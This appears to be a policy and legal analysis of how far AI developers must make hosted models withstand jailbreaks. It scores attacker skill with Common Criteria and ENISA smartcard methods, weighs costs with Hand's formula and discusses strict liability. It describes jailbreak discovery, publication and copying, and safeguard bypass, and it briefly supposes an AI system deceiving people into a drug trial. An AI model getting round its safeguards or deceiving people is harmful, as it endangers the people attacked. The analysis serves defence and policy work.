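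OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with developing attacks, and OpenAI then added protections against them. The searches could use the model's private reasoning and OpenAI's internal safeguard policies, which outside attackers cannot see. One part of this work took about 200,000 hours of computing on A100-class chips, not counting the computing used by the attacking models. If such a chip rents for $1 to $2 an hour, the total is $200,000 to $400,000, which an expert team could afford but an amateur could not.

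Stronger safeguards also block more requests from honest users. In a test by SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation, Astra refused 82.9% of the biology requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the share of harmless requests that it blocked also rose, from 1% to 4.7%. Some safeguards also need extra computing power. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

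In court, OpenAI could use these tests to show that it looked hard for weaknesses, and a victim could use them to show that OpenAI knew what kinds of jailbreak worked.

### Different safeguards for different users

Much of what hackers do is also the daily work of paid security testers. Anthropic concluded that the difference is who does the work and who authorised it. It decided that Fable 5 should block such work until the company could better restrict access to people it knew to be legitimate.

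Requests to Anthropic's public model, Fable 5, on some sensitive topics went to the weaker Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Trusted partners could use Mythos 5 instead. Anthropic has since widened access to Mythos. Organisations doing cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply through verification programmes to use Mythos 5.2, the less restricted counterpart of Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

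OpenAI does something similar with Astra through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Security professionals often write code to prove that a flaw is exploitable. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of such tasks with standard access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. OpenAI also gives accounts that look risky a stricter version, which refuses most requests that could be used for either attack or defence.

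Vetting lets a developer set different levels of safeguards for different users. The amateur who claimed to be on a red team would have to prove it before he got more help. Vetting also changes the result of Hand's formula, because strict safeguards on the public model are less of a burden if honest professionals can get what they need another way. A developer therefore has less excuse for releasing a public model that gives strangers more help based on unverified claims.

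Vetting can fail, however, and the wrong person then gets a more dangerous model. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help even well-resourced attackers. The alleged leader of the Seoul ring had once worked for a security company, so he might have passed a check of his employment history. A state could set up a company with a plausible website and real staff to pass vetting. OpenAI's plans for Astra also cover stolen accounts, and individuals must turn on extra account security before using Daybreak Blue.

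Honest people also lose access if they cannot prove who they are or are still waiting for approval. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged its limits would prevent some legitimate work on fixing vulnerabilities. Vetting does not work for open-weight models, since anyone who downloads one can pass it on.

### What six companies agree about

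In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum compared the hacking triggers of six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). It found an emerging consensus on two triggers: a model that significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and a model that can carry out a whole attack without human intervention.

The companies differ in the details. Amazon's trigger refers to a "moderately skilled actor", such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking. Microsoft's highest level includes help for a "well-resourced and expert actor". But the Forum found that frameworks generally do not discuss highly skilled, well-resourced attackers, even though these may be able to do the most harm. The Forum notes that such attackers may also gain less from a model. It found no agreed meaning for "significant" help. It also left open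 whether to worry more about many novices who each become slightly more dangerous or about one attacker who becomes much more dangerous.

The triggers in this consensus determine only when a model needs safeguards, so a developer would be wrong to cite it as evidence that the industry expects companies to plan mainly for amateurs. The Forum's report expressly leaves out jailbreak prevention and therefore contains no agreement about whose jailbreaks those safeguards should withstand.

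### The tugs without radios

In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), fifteen years before he wrote his formula, Judge Learned Hand considered how much an industry's usual practice should matter. In March 1928 two tugs, one of them the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off the New Jersey coast. Other tugs on the route had heard radio forecasts of bad weather and taken shelter, but these two had no working receivers.

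The tugs' owner could point out that only one line supplied radios and the others left it to their crews. Hand accepted that "in most cases reasonable prudence is in fact common prudence", but he still held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices" and that courts must decide in the end what care requires. A suitable radio was cheap and fairly reliable, and a crew could use it to learn of a storm they could not yet see.

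Under the Third Restatement, too, following an industry's custom is evidence of reasonable care and departing from it is evidence of carelessness, but neither is conclusive. The main exception is medicine, where the profession's own practice has traditionally set the standard of care.

So a developer that trained its model to refuse, hired a red team and banned abusive accounts, as its rivals did, would have useful evidence that it was careful. It could still lose if it left out a cheap and effective test that its rivals had also neglected. RAND's hacking retest, which cost less than $20, is a good candidate for such a test.

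In *The T.J. Hooper*, the tugs' owner had not supplied radios, although working ones were on sale. The decision does not require companies to adopt every precaution that somebody has invented. Nobody can buy a safeguard that reliably stops expert teams for six months, so a developer that lacks one is in a much better legal position than the tugs' owner.

### Can a handful of companies form a custom?

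These companies' practice is arguably a custom because very few companies can build such models. Six of them may make up a large part of the industry, as six tug owners would not. They face similar dangers and have settled on similar precautions. Several have also signed the European code of practice, which requires testers to match the abilities of likely misusers.

But common practice is persuasive mainly because many people have tried it over a long time and found that it works. The AI companies' practice is too new to have been tested that way. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. It also changes what it blocks from one model to the next. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.1's safeguards are meant to block the same risky exchanges as Fable 5's, except that they allow some searching for software vulnerabilities.

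The six companies' agreement is also less impressive because they discuss these questions with each other through the Forum. They would all save money if courts accepted a low standard. Customers can push an industry to take more care by buying elsewhere, but the hospital that a hacker attacks is usually not the AI company's customer.

Competition can weaken a shared practice too. OpenAI's framework lets the company reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, stay more protective than the rival and conclude that the overall risk would not meaningfully rise. Anthropic's policy once committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, the company rewrote the policy in February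 2026 mainly because it feared that less responsible developers would take the lead if it slowed down alone.

That fear may be well founded, but *The T.J. Hooper* gives little support to a company that lowers its safeguards because others have. A rival's poorly safeguarded model is more relevant to causation than to the standard of care, because the attacker might have used that model instead.

A victim may not need to prove that a precaution is customary. In Hand's case, one tug line's use of radios was enough to show that they were practical, and he thought that those who had them were right and the others "too slack". If one company can verify its users before giving them hacking tools, a victim can ask why a similar company did not. The practice of six companies is therefore better evidence that the precautions they take are feasible than that it is reasonable to leave others out.

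### Can a victim use a company's own framework against it?

OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt development of a model that reaches the "Critical" level in hacking until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached that level. It had already delayed parts of Astra's development while it strengthened its protections, and it concluded that these were sufficient for release. If a victim could prove that OpenAI had continued development before it specified the safeguards, the victim would want the jury to hear that evidence. Nobody has shown that OpenAI did so.

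The victim would have a good argument, because the company wrote the rule, understood the danger better than any juror could, and evidently thought the precaution was practical. OpenAI also published its framework partly so that the public could trust it. Companies' other statements can help to prove foreseeability. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic expected adversaries who could profit from Fable 5's abilities to be "motivated to try to circumvent our safety measures". That statement would make it hard for Anthropic to argue that it had not foreseen skilled attackers.

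The company would reply that a promise to be unusually careful should not become the legal minimum, because companies would then promise less. New York's highest court accepted a version of this argument in *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005), where one audience member fell on another and injured her. The court held that breaking an internal rule is not in itself negligence, and is not even evidence of negligence if the rule demands more than reasonable care. Many other courts let the jury hear about such rules but do not treat them as the legal standard.

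New York's approach seems right for a rule that goes beyond reasonable care, but someone has to decide whether a given rule does. A jury can compare an ordinary business's rule with what similar businesses do, but there are so few AI developers that a jury has little to compare, and the company's own rule may be the best evidence of what a careful expert would have done. A sensible compromise would be to admit the framework as evidence of what the company knew and could have done, and to tell the jury that breaking it does not prove negligence.

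The wording of the promise would also matter. Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations to the industry, and describes its safety roadmaps as setting public goals, not "hard commitments". It also keeps a separate document for compliance with laws such as California's SB 53. A victim who relied on the recommendation about well-resourced attackers would therefore have trouble calling it a broken promise, but could still use it as evidence that Anthropic knew such attackers were a danger.

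Publishing nothing may not make a company legally safer. Regulators in California and the EU already require large developers to write frameworks, and *The T.J. Hooper* lets a victim rely on what other companies do. A victim suing a developer with no framework could still show the jury its rivals' frameworks.

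## How do other fields rate an attacker's skill?

The AI companies' frameworks describe attackers with words such as "novice" and "well-resourced", which readers can interpret very differently. Makers of passport chips, payment terminals and similar products have had a more exact system for decades. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying secure products, a laboratory attacks the product and scores each attack that works. Attacks that take more time, skill and equipment score higher. The maker chooses in advance how strong an attacker the product should withstand, and the product fails if the laboratory breaks it with an attack that scores low enough for such an attacker to carry out.

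### Points for an attack

Government agencies from twelve countries, including the US National Security Agency, contributed to the testing manual, Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2017). The next edition, Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), keeps the same five factors and the same points:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0; up to a week 1; up to two weeks 2; up to a month 4; then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for two, three, four, five and six months; longer 19 |
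| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Access ("window of opportunity") | Unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several kinds of bespoke 9 |

Elapsed time covers finding the weakness, developing the attack and carrying it out. A proficient person knows how that type of product behaves, and an expert also knows the techniques for devising new attacks. Restricted knowledge is information the maker shares under a confidentiality agreement, and critical knowledge is information only a few individuals have. Access depends on how long the attacker needs the product and how many copies the attack uses up. Anyone can download standard equipment. Specialised equipment might mean hundreds of linked computers, and bespoke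 equipment is custom-made, tightly controlled or very expensive.

The lowest-scoring attack that works determines the product's rating. The last column shows the smartcard industry's own points and bands, which are explained below.

| The product resists attackers rated | Lowest successful score, general method | Lowest successful score, smartcards |
|---|---|---|
| No rating | 0–9 | 0–15 |
| Basic | 10–13 | 16–20 |
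| Enhanced-Basic | 14–19 | 21–24 |
| Moderate | 20–24 | 25–30 |
| High | 25 or more | 31 or more |

Suppose a maker claims that its product resists attackers rated High, and the laboratory breaks it with an attack worth 21 points. The product resists only Moderate attackers, so it fails. The manual also scores an attack on a weak computer terminal lock that accepts PINs as short as four digits and allows 60 guesses an hour. A layman would need about 42 hours on average to guess the PIN. That attack scores 1, and the lock gets no rating.

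Common Criteria says the values are "not mathematically proven" and lets laboratories adjust them for different technologies. Some of the weights look odd. For example, a layman who needs six months scores 17 for time alone, while an expert who needs a week scores 7 for time and expertise together. Weaknesses that are hard to exploit individually may also be much easier to exploit together, so evaluators can't rely entirely on separate scores.

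The method scores the attack regardless of who carries it out, so being a spy adds no points. The red-team story in the OALABS logs would score 0 or 1, because it took a layman minutes with public information and an ordinary computer. The hypothetical specialists' jailbreak would score 17 for taking six months, 6 for expertise, 4 for specialised equipment and 10 for needing more than a month of access, for a total of 37, well above the 25-point threshold for High.

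The manual gives no points for motivation, which it treats as too hard to turn into a probability of attack. A highly motivated attacker will also tend to acquire more skill and equipment, which the other factors count.

### Finding an attack and repeating it

The general method gives one score to the whole attack. Smartcard makers and their customers found this inadequate, because a card that only an expert can break today may be easy to break once somebody publishes a script. The EU's certification scheme therefore scores finding an attack separately from repeating it, using *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (February 2025) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) added that document to the scheme's applicable rules in December.

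| Factor | Finding | Repeating |
|---|---|---|
| Time: under an hour / a day / a week / a month / over a month / over four months | 0 / 1 / 2 / 3 / 5 / 6 | 0 / 3 / 4 / 6 / 8 / 10 |
| Expertise: layman / proficient / expert / several fields | 0 / 2 / 5 / 7 | 0 / 2 / 4 / 6 |
| Knowledge: public / restricted / sensitive / critical | 0 / 2 / 4 / 6 | 0 / 2 / 3 / 5 |
| Cards needed: under 10 / under 30 / under 100 / over 100 | 0 / 1 / 2 / 3 | 0 / 2 / 4 / 6 |
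| Equipment: none / standard / specialised / bespoke / several kinds of bespoke | 0 / 1 / 3 / 5 / 7 | 0 / 2 / 4 / 6 / 8 |
| Special test cards: public or not needed / restricted / sensitive / critical | 0 / 2 / 5 / 9 | Not allowed |

The evaluator adds the two scores. The scale for finding an attack also has a 9-point level for knowledge that the maker guards even more closely than "critical" knowledge. Needing most of a day adds 1 point for finding an attack but 3 for repeating it, presumably because every later attacker has to spend that day again.

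ENISA assumes that someone other than the person who discovered the attack repeats it, following step-by-step instructions that identify the equipment and any mathematics needed. In a footnote, ENISA calls this the worst case. Criminals who attack cards for profit may not want to share a method with rival gangs.

Repeating an attack sometimes earns no points, for example when the finder extracts a master key that every card shares and can include it in the instructions. After a date set by the certifiers, the scheme also stops giving points for inventing a new technique, so a later card gets no extra points even if the attack that breaks it took a year to invent.

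### A worked score for an AI model

In a hypothetical case, an expert in language models spends two weeks trying to jailbreak a hosted model, using ordinary accounts, public information and a laptop, and finds a wording that makes the model help with hacking. The expert posts the wording on a forum, where an amateur copies it and gets the same help in under an hour.

| Factor | General method | Smartcards: finding | Smartcards: repeating |
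|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Expertise | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Knowledge | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Access | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 12 | 9 | 2 |

By the general method, the jailbreak scores 12, so the model resists attackers rated Basic. Four of those points are for access, because the expert had to use the developer's servers for two weeks and might have lost the accounts. Someone with a private copy of an open-weight model would not run that risk, so the same jailbreak would score 8 and the model would get no rating.

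On the smartcard scale, the total is 11, again too low for a rating. The two parts of the total are more informative. While the expert keeps the method secret, anyone else would have to do 9 points' worth of work to find it. Once the post appears, anyone with a computer can repeat the attack with 2 points' worth of work.

A second invented jailbreak takes a proficient user an afternoon to find, and takes another proficient user an afternoon to repeat each time, because the conversation has to be adapted to the task. It scores 4 for finding and 7 for repeating, for the same total of 11. If both jailbreaks were posted on the same forum, the first would be far more dangerous, because thousands of amateurs could use it at once. The second would be more dangerous if nobody shared jailbreaks, because many more people could find it.

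Sharing makes an even bigger difference to the rating of the specialists' six-month jailbreak. On the smartcard scale, finding it scores 14 points (6 for time, 5 for expertise and 3 for equipment). Repeating it adds 2 if anyone can paste the result into a chat window. The total of 16 is just enough for Basic, whereas the general method put it far into High. This is partly because the smartcard table gives at most 6 points for time spent searching, compared with 19 in the general table. The lower maximum makes sense if only one attacker ever has to do the search.

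On this scale, a jailbreak that relies only on public information and that an amateur can copy in under an hour scores at most 25 points, even if finding it took several kinds of expert, more than four months and several kinds of custom-made equipment. A model with such a jailbreak therefore cannot earn a High rating, which requires 31 points.

The low score for repeating a published jailbreak matters much less if the developer of a hosted model blocks it before most people see it. ENISA gives the example of a card whose keys stop working within days of the owner reporting it lost. An attack that takes a week to extract the keys is "not practical", so it does not count against the card. But the developer has to know about the jailbreak and block it before amateurs can use it, which takes them only as long as copying a paragraph of text.

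### Three other scales

IEC 62443, a family of standards for industrial control systems such as those in factories and power stations, has four security levels:

- Level 1 protects against casual or accidental violations.
- Level 2 protects against deliberate attacks by simple means, with few resources, general skills and low motivation.
- Level 3 protects against sophisticated attacks with moderate resources, moderate motivation and specific knowledge of industrial systems.
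- Level 4 protects against similar attacks with extensive resources and high motivation.

Standards committees wrote the definitions, but the plant's owner chooses a target level after assessing the risks. The owner can divide the plant into zones and set a high target for the system that shuts down a reactor vessel and a low one for the office printers. The definitions are much vaguer than the Common Criteria's points. For example, two engineers could easily disagree about whether an attacker with $100,000 has "moderate" resources or "extended" resources, the standard's term for the top level.

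RAND, the research institute that ran the hacking trial, instead rates attackers by their people, time and money. It devised five levels of "operational capacity" for protecting the trained parameters of AI models from theft. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines the levels in full and extends them to the theft of research ideas.

| Level | People | Time | Budget for the operation |
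|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | 100 people from several professions, with state resources | A year | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion |

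RAND's researchers consulted security experts to set the levels. Attackers at each level can do everything that attackers at lower levels can, and each AI company or government can decide which level of attacker to protect against. Level 3 is almost identical to the European code's definition of a "non-state external threat".

RAND (2024), which introduced the levels, excluded misuse through ordinary access to a model. It also warned against estimating an attack's difficulty from its full cost. A state that has already built a $500,000 hacking tool can reuse it for very little, so it does not spend $500,000 on each victim. Anyone who already has a working jailbreak can likewise reuse it for very little.

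The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets a fixed level of attacker, called the "design basis threat", that the owner of a nuclear plant must be able to defend against. It has one version for sabotage and another for the theft of material that could go into a weapon. The public description, in section 73.1 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, covers well-trained, dedicated attackers who are willing to kill or die. They may have automatic weapons, vehicle bombs, help from an insider and the ability to attack computers, but the number of attackers is secret.

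The government is responsible for defending against attacks above that level. Under section 50.13, an owner does not have to design a plant to withstand an attack by an "enemy of the United States", whether a foreign government or anyone else. The NRC also left the defence against hijacked aircraft to the federal government, reasoning that there was a limit to what it could expect of a private guard force. A federal appeals court upheld that decision in 2009.

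The arrangement tells companies exactly where their duty ends, but it also gives them a strong interest in where the regulator sets that limit. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the NRC for removing some weapons from a draft after the industry objected. The auditors thought this made it look as if the NRC had described the attackers companies were willing to defend against, rather than the likely ones.

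A similar division would be harder to apply to AI. Soldiers and fighter aircraft can defend a nuclear plant, but no government agency intercepts what a foreign spy's account sends to a developer's servers. If a developer did not have to stop state teams from jailbreaking its model, someone would have to show that the government could stop them another way.

### What carries over to AI models

Separate scores for finding and repeating an attack would also work well for AI models. Instead of calling the best jailbreak its testers found "sophisticated", a developer could give the much more useful report that it took an expert two weeks to find and that an amateur with instructions repeated it in under an hour.

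The smartcard rules also account for testers who have advantages that real attackers lack. To save time, a laboratory may use special cards with some protections switched off. It then works out one score for an attacker with only ordinary cards and another for what the laboratory did. The second score includes up to 9 points for the difficulty of obtaining the special cards. The lower score usually counts. AI red teams often have similar advantages. Those who tested OpenAI's Astra could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request, so an outsider might need longer to find the same jailbreak.

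Evaluators must also consider "sibling products", which are cards already on sale that share features with the new card but have weaker protections, because attackers can practise on them. Someone preparing to attack a new hosted model might likewise practise on an older model or a similar open-weight one.

Certification fits less well because AI models change so often. ENISA expects testing a new chip to take about three months of one person's work, and a generation of cards may stay in use for three to five years. Anthropic went from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 within one year, and it can change a classifier without releasing a new model. Under the European Commission's rules, a change that repairs an exploitable weakness is a "major change", which requires a new evaluation, so a developer that blocked a new jailbreak every week would never finish being certified. Certifiers could also withdraw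 the certificate of an unchanged model, because the rules allow for reassessment when new threats appear.

Large numbers of attackers can also reach a hosted model from anywhere. Someone attacking smartcards has to buy or steal them and may destroy dozens in the process, which is why the table gives points for the number of cards. A failed prompt destroys nothing, and the nearest equivalent to a destroyed card is an account that the developer closes. Identity checks and bans could therefore raise an attack's score, because each attempt would risk an account that is hard to replace.

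None of these scores depends on how many people will try, so a model can score fairly well and still be used against many victims. RAND estimated the chance that a single operation would succeed, and noted that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts. In the example for Hand's formula, 10,000 attempts a year with a 2% chance of success each would produce 200 break-ins.

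Another difficulty is that a model may refuse a request and then comply when the user sends it again. The Common Criteria can account for some of this by converting the chance of success into expected time, as with the pass number. If a jailbreak works once in 50 tries and each try takes a minute, it takes 50 minutes on average. If the developer closes an account after ten failures, the attacker needs about five accounts. But the laboratory has to repeat its tests enough times to see the jailbreak work. With only 20 tries, it would have a two-in-three chance of seeing no success and wrongly concluding that the jailbreak did not work.

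The points for expertise are probably the hardest to transfer, because AI systems can now supply the expertise. Sperisen and colleagues found that an AI agent could solve all of RAND's hacking challenges from simple prompts, so it no longer made much sense to give those challenges an expert's 6 points. The same could happen with jailbreaking. If an amateur could use an AI system to find the invented jailbreak in the same two weeks, the general score would fall from 12 to 6, and the model would lose its Basic rating even though it hadn't changed.

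An evaluator could score a person together with the AI tools available at the time. ENISA already expects to revise its list of equipment as computing gets cheaper and new tools appear. Equipment may also become a better guide to an attacker's strength than expertise. Anthropic expects that people's requests to a model will reveal less over time about how dangerous they are, and that the software they build around the model will reveal more. Under the Common Criteria, very sophisticated software written for an attack can count as bespoke equipment, worth 7 points, but it becomes standard equipment, worth 0 points, once its author puts it online for anyone to download.

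## How could a threshold be set for a particular model?

The Common Criteria let a laboratory measure how strong an attacker a smartcard can withstand, but someone still has to decide how strong an attacker it must withstand. Four approaches are plausible for AI. A regulator could set one level for all models, or a level that rises with the severity of the potential harm. It could instead require each model to withstand the best attack known at release. Or legislators could set no level and make developers pay for any harm that results.

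### Fixed levels, rising levels and known attacks

Models differ too much for a single level, such as "every model must withstand a skilled criminal", to work well. The developer of a small translation model would have to pay for defences against people who have no use for it, while the developer of a model that can shut down an electricity grid could ignore expert teams. A single level would still have advantages, because developers would know what to build, regulators could enforce it easily and buyers could compare models directly. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), who work at the AI safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, match the effort to the model instead. They would reserve the heaviest checks for open-weight models that surpass the best closed ones.

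Hand's reasoning supports a threshold that rises with the severity of the harm, because a larger loss justifies a costlier safeguard. Some companies already describe attackers of several strengths. Zhang (2026) compared the safety policies of twelve developers in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. Meta's policy on chemical and biological weapons covers attackers ranging from small cells with low or moderate skill to well-resourced groups of highly skilled people. Magic, a smaller developer, describes a hacker unusually precisely, as a talented computer-science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million of computing on breaking critical infrastructure. At least three of the twelve policies describe no attacker.

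The same ability can lead to very different harms. Someone who asks a model to find a flaw in a factory's control software may want to fix it, blackmail the factory or practise for an attack on a power station. The developer can't always tell which, so it may have to protect the ability as strictly as the worst use requires, and honest engineers will then lose some help.

If a model had to withstand the best known attack, nobody would need to guess about attackers. The developer would collect the published jailbreaks and try them all, and would be unlikely to overlook the red-team story. The standard would also rise whenever a researcher published a better attack. But it would protect the public only against attacks known at the time of release. Ramakrishnan points out that people may discover the most effective ways to draw out a model's abilities only after its release.

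This design can also be too strict. The UK's AI Security Institute has found weaknesses in every system it has tested, so a rule that counted every expert's attack might forbid all releases. Open-weight models would fail because it is well known that retraining can remove their refusals. Known attacks are better used to set a minimum standard. Whatever level a regulator chooses, no developer should release a hosted model if an amateur could bypass its safeguards by copying a published method.

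### Strict liability instead of a level

Gabriel Weil would let developers set the threshold themselves. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he proposed that they pay for the harm their most advanced models cause even if they took reasonable care. In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he said the main advantage is that the government needn't know which precautions work. The companies have most of the expertise, and they would have a reason to use it.

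The proposal is partly meant to fill a gap in negligence law. Suppose OpenAI does all the standard testing, and somebody then jailbreaks its model to run a huge internet scam. Weil writes in *Your AI Breaks It?* that OpenAI would probably owe the victims nothing, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold. Strict liability would make OpenAI pay, which would give it a reason to look for a better safeguard or wait until one existed.

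In the invented example for Hand's formula, a safeguard against skilled criminals prevented $16 million of harm a year and cost the developer $10 million. Suppose it also blocks work worth $10 million a year to honest security professionals. The full cost is then $20 million, so reasonable care no longer requires the safeguard, and under negligence law the victims bear the $16 million themselves.

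Under strict liability, the developer would owe them the $16 million. Since that is more than its own $10 million, it would install the safeguard. Society would be $4 million worse off, because the developer doesn't bear most of the security professionals' loss. This example illustrates Ramakrishnan's objection about lost benefits. Only a payment for helping security professionals would change the developer's decision. Weil's answer to the objection, a general subsidy, would not, because the developer would receive the money with or without the safeguard.

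The attacker's skill would also matter under strict liability. A victim would no longer have to prove carelessness but would still have to prove causation, which is harder when the attacker is skilled. The developer might therefore pay for most break-ins by amateurs but few by experts, which would give it little financial reason to guard against experts.

No company can pay for a catastrophe, and Weil told AXRP that insurance policies tend to stop at about $10 billion. He would therefore have courts add punitive damages when a smaller accident suggests that a disaster could have happened. In his example, an AI system deceives 100 people into joining a drug trial, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. If the jury finds that using the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected loss is $2 billion, so each victim receives an extra $20 million in punitive damages.

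This works only if smaller accidents are common enough. Weil calculates that if ten occur for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover a catastrophe only ten times larger than the most a company can insure. Amateurs will probably cause plenty of smaller accidents that serve as warnings, but a state team preparing to attack an electricity grid has every reason to avoid causing any.

Ramakrishnan considers a narrower rule that would impose strict liability only for abnormally dangerous abilities. A court would then have to decide whether finding flaws in complicated code counts, or only carrying out a whole attack. He thinks a court could decide this sensibly only by asking how much risk each ability creates and what justifies releasing it, which courts already ask in negligence cases. The answer might also change over time, because under the Third Restatement an activity in common use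 can't be abnormally dangerous, and many companies may soon offer models with these abilities.

A legislature could avoid some of this by defining the harm instead of the ability. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, would impose strict liability when a frontier model causes at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. In *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the institute argues that victims can't prove negligence when the evidence is inside the company. That is a good argument for strict liability in catastrophes, but the bill wouldn't help the 14 companies in the OALABS logs.

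A Rhode Island bill that Weil helped to design would not help them either, because the amateur intended every break-in. The bill makes the developer liable for an AI system's wrongful conduct only if the user neither intended nor could have foreseen it, as Weil (2025) explains in *The Case for AI Liability*.

Strict liability is therefore most useful as an added rule for catastrophes, where ordinary damages and ordinary caution are both likely to be inadequate. For other harms, the most workable design is probably a threshold for attacker skill that rises with the severity of the harm and always covers known attacks.

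### From a list of harms to a level

To set the threshold, the developer should first list the harms the model could contribute to, from mildest to worst. In the invented example, these range from an amateur's break-in costing $50,000 to an attack on an electricity grid costing $50 billion.

It then estimates how many people at each level will try. A real developer would have to base this estimate on its banned accounts, police reports and what security companies see on criminal forums. It would do better to give a range than a single number.

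Next, the developer should estimate how much the model adds to the tools attackers already have. It should test the model as attackers would use it, since they can improve it cheaply. Wei's *The “Bubble” of Risk* describes Princeton research in which less than $36 of computing raised an AI agent's success on a set of hacking challenges by more than 40%. Testing only the unmodified model would not have revealed this improvement.

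The comparison should include open-weight models because they can change the answer. Suppose a free model already offers similar help, so that the new model accounts for 30% of the amateurs' harm instead of 90%. The safeguard against amateurs then prevents 54 break-ins a year instead of 162. That saves $2.7 million, which is less than the $3 million the safeguard costs.

Some legislators would not allow this comparison. Like California's SB 53, *The Frontier Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, lets a developer point to a textbook with the same information but not to another general-purpose model, even an open-weight model that nobody can withdraw.

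A reasonable compromise is to count an open-weight model only if the attackers in question could use it. Amateurs may be unable to use the largest models, which need expensive hardware, unless somebody hosts a copy for them. A rival's hosted model should count as if the rival had taken reasonable care.

Each developer in a series could show that its model adds only a little risk to the one before, but Tse and colleagues warn that these small increases can add up to a large one. They want developers to review the cumulative trend. Developers could do this by comparing each new model with the tools of two years earlier as well as today's.

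### When experts publish their method

The developer can now compare the harm each safeguard prevents with all its drawbacks, including the honest work it blocks. For this comparison, the model again accounts for 90% of the harm the amateurs cause.

| Attackers the safeguard must stop | Harm averted a year | Full cost a year | Required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | $8.1 million | $3 million | Yes |
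| Skilled criminals who keep their method secret | $16 million | $20 million | No |
| Skilled criminals whose published method works all year | $24.1 million | $20 million | Yes |
| Skilled criminals whose published method works for a month | $16.7 million | $20 million | No |
| State teams, at $500 million an attack | $6.25 million | $60 million | No |
| State teams attacking an electricity grid | $625 million | $60 million | Yes |

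If only skilled criminals can use their jailbreak, reasonable care doesn't require the $20 million safeguard. But if the criminals publish the jailbreak and amateurs copy it, the cheap safeguard against amateurs stops working, and the $8.1 million of harm it prevented comes back. The $20 million safeguard, which stops skilled criminals from finding the jailbreak, now prevents $24.1 million of harm, so reasonable care requires it.

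A developer may therefore owe it to the public to make a model resist expert attackers, because amateurs copy their methods. This is true even if the experts' own crimes would not justify the expense, or if the experts are researchers who commit no crime.

Victims of amateurs would also be best able to enforce the duty, because amateurs depend far more on the model than skilled criminals do.

The result depends on how long a published jailbreak keeps working. The $20 million safeguard is worth its cost if copying restores at least $4 million, or about half, of the amateurs' harm. A developer whose model is open to copied jailbreaks for less than six months of the year in total can reasonably leave the safeguard out. A developer that takes longer to fix them has to build something stronger from the start. So a threshold for a hosted model should specify a repair time as well as an attacker.

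Nobody will know in advance whether criminals will share a method. They may keep it secret, but academic researchers usually publish methods, and paid users leak them. A developer that assumes a method will stay secret should have some evidence for that.

### Stating the level

Words such as "skilled criminal" are too vague for a test. Zhang would describe an attacker by technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. For the invented model, assuming slow repairs, the developer might write:

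| | Ordinary break-ins | Attack on an electricity grid |
|---|---|---|
| People | Two | 100 |
| Working time | 300 hours in total | A year, full-time |
| Bypass skill | One has attacked language models professionally | Several leading specialists |
| Subject skill | Professional hackers | Experts in hacking and power systems |
| Access | Ordinary accounts and public information | Also stolen and fraudulently verified accounts |
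| Computing budget | $5,000 | $5 million |
| Repair time after publication | One week | One day |

These numbers are invented too, but a tester could act on them and another company could compare them with its own. The computing budget matters because attackers can replace their own labour with automated attempts. Wei considers computing an imperfect but convenient measure of what an attacker can do.

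The developer should write the level down before testing begins. Otherwise it can see what the model withstood and then claim that this was the level it had in mind. Zhang compares this to medical trials, in which researchers register what they plan to measure before they have results.

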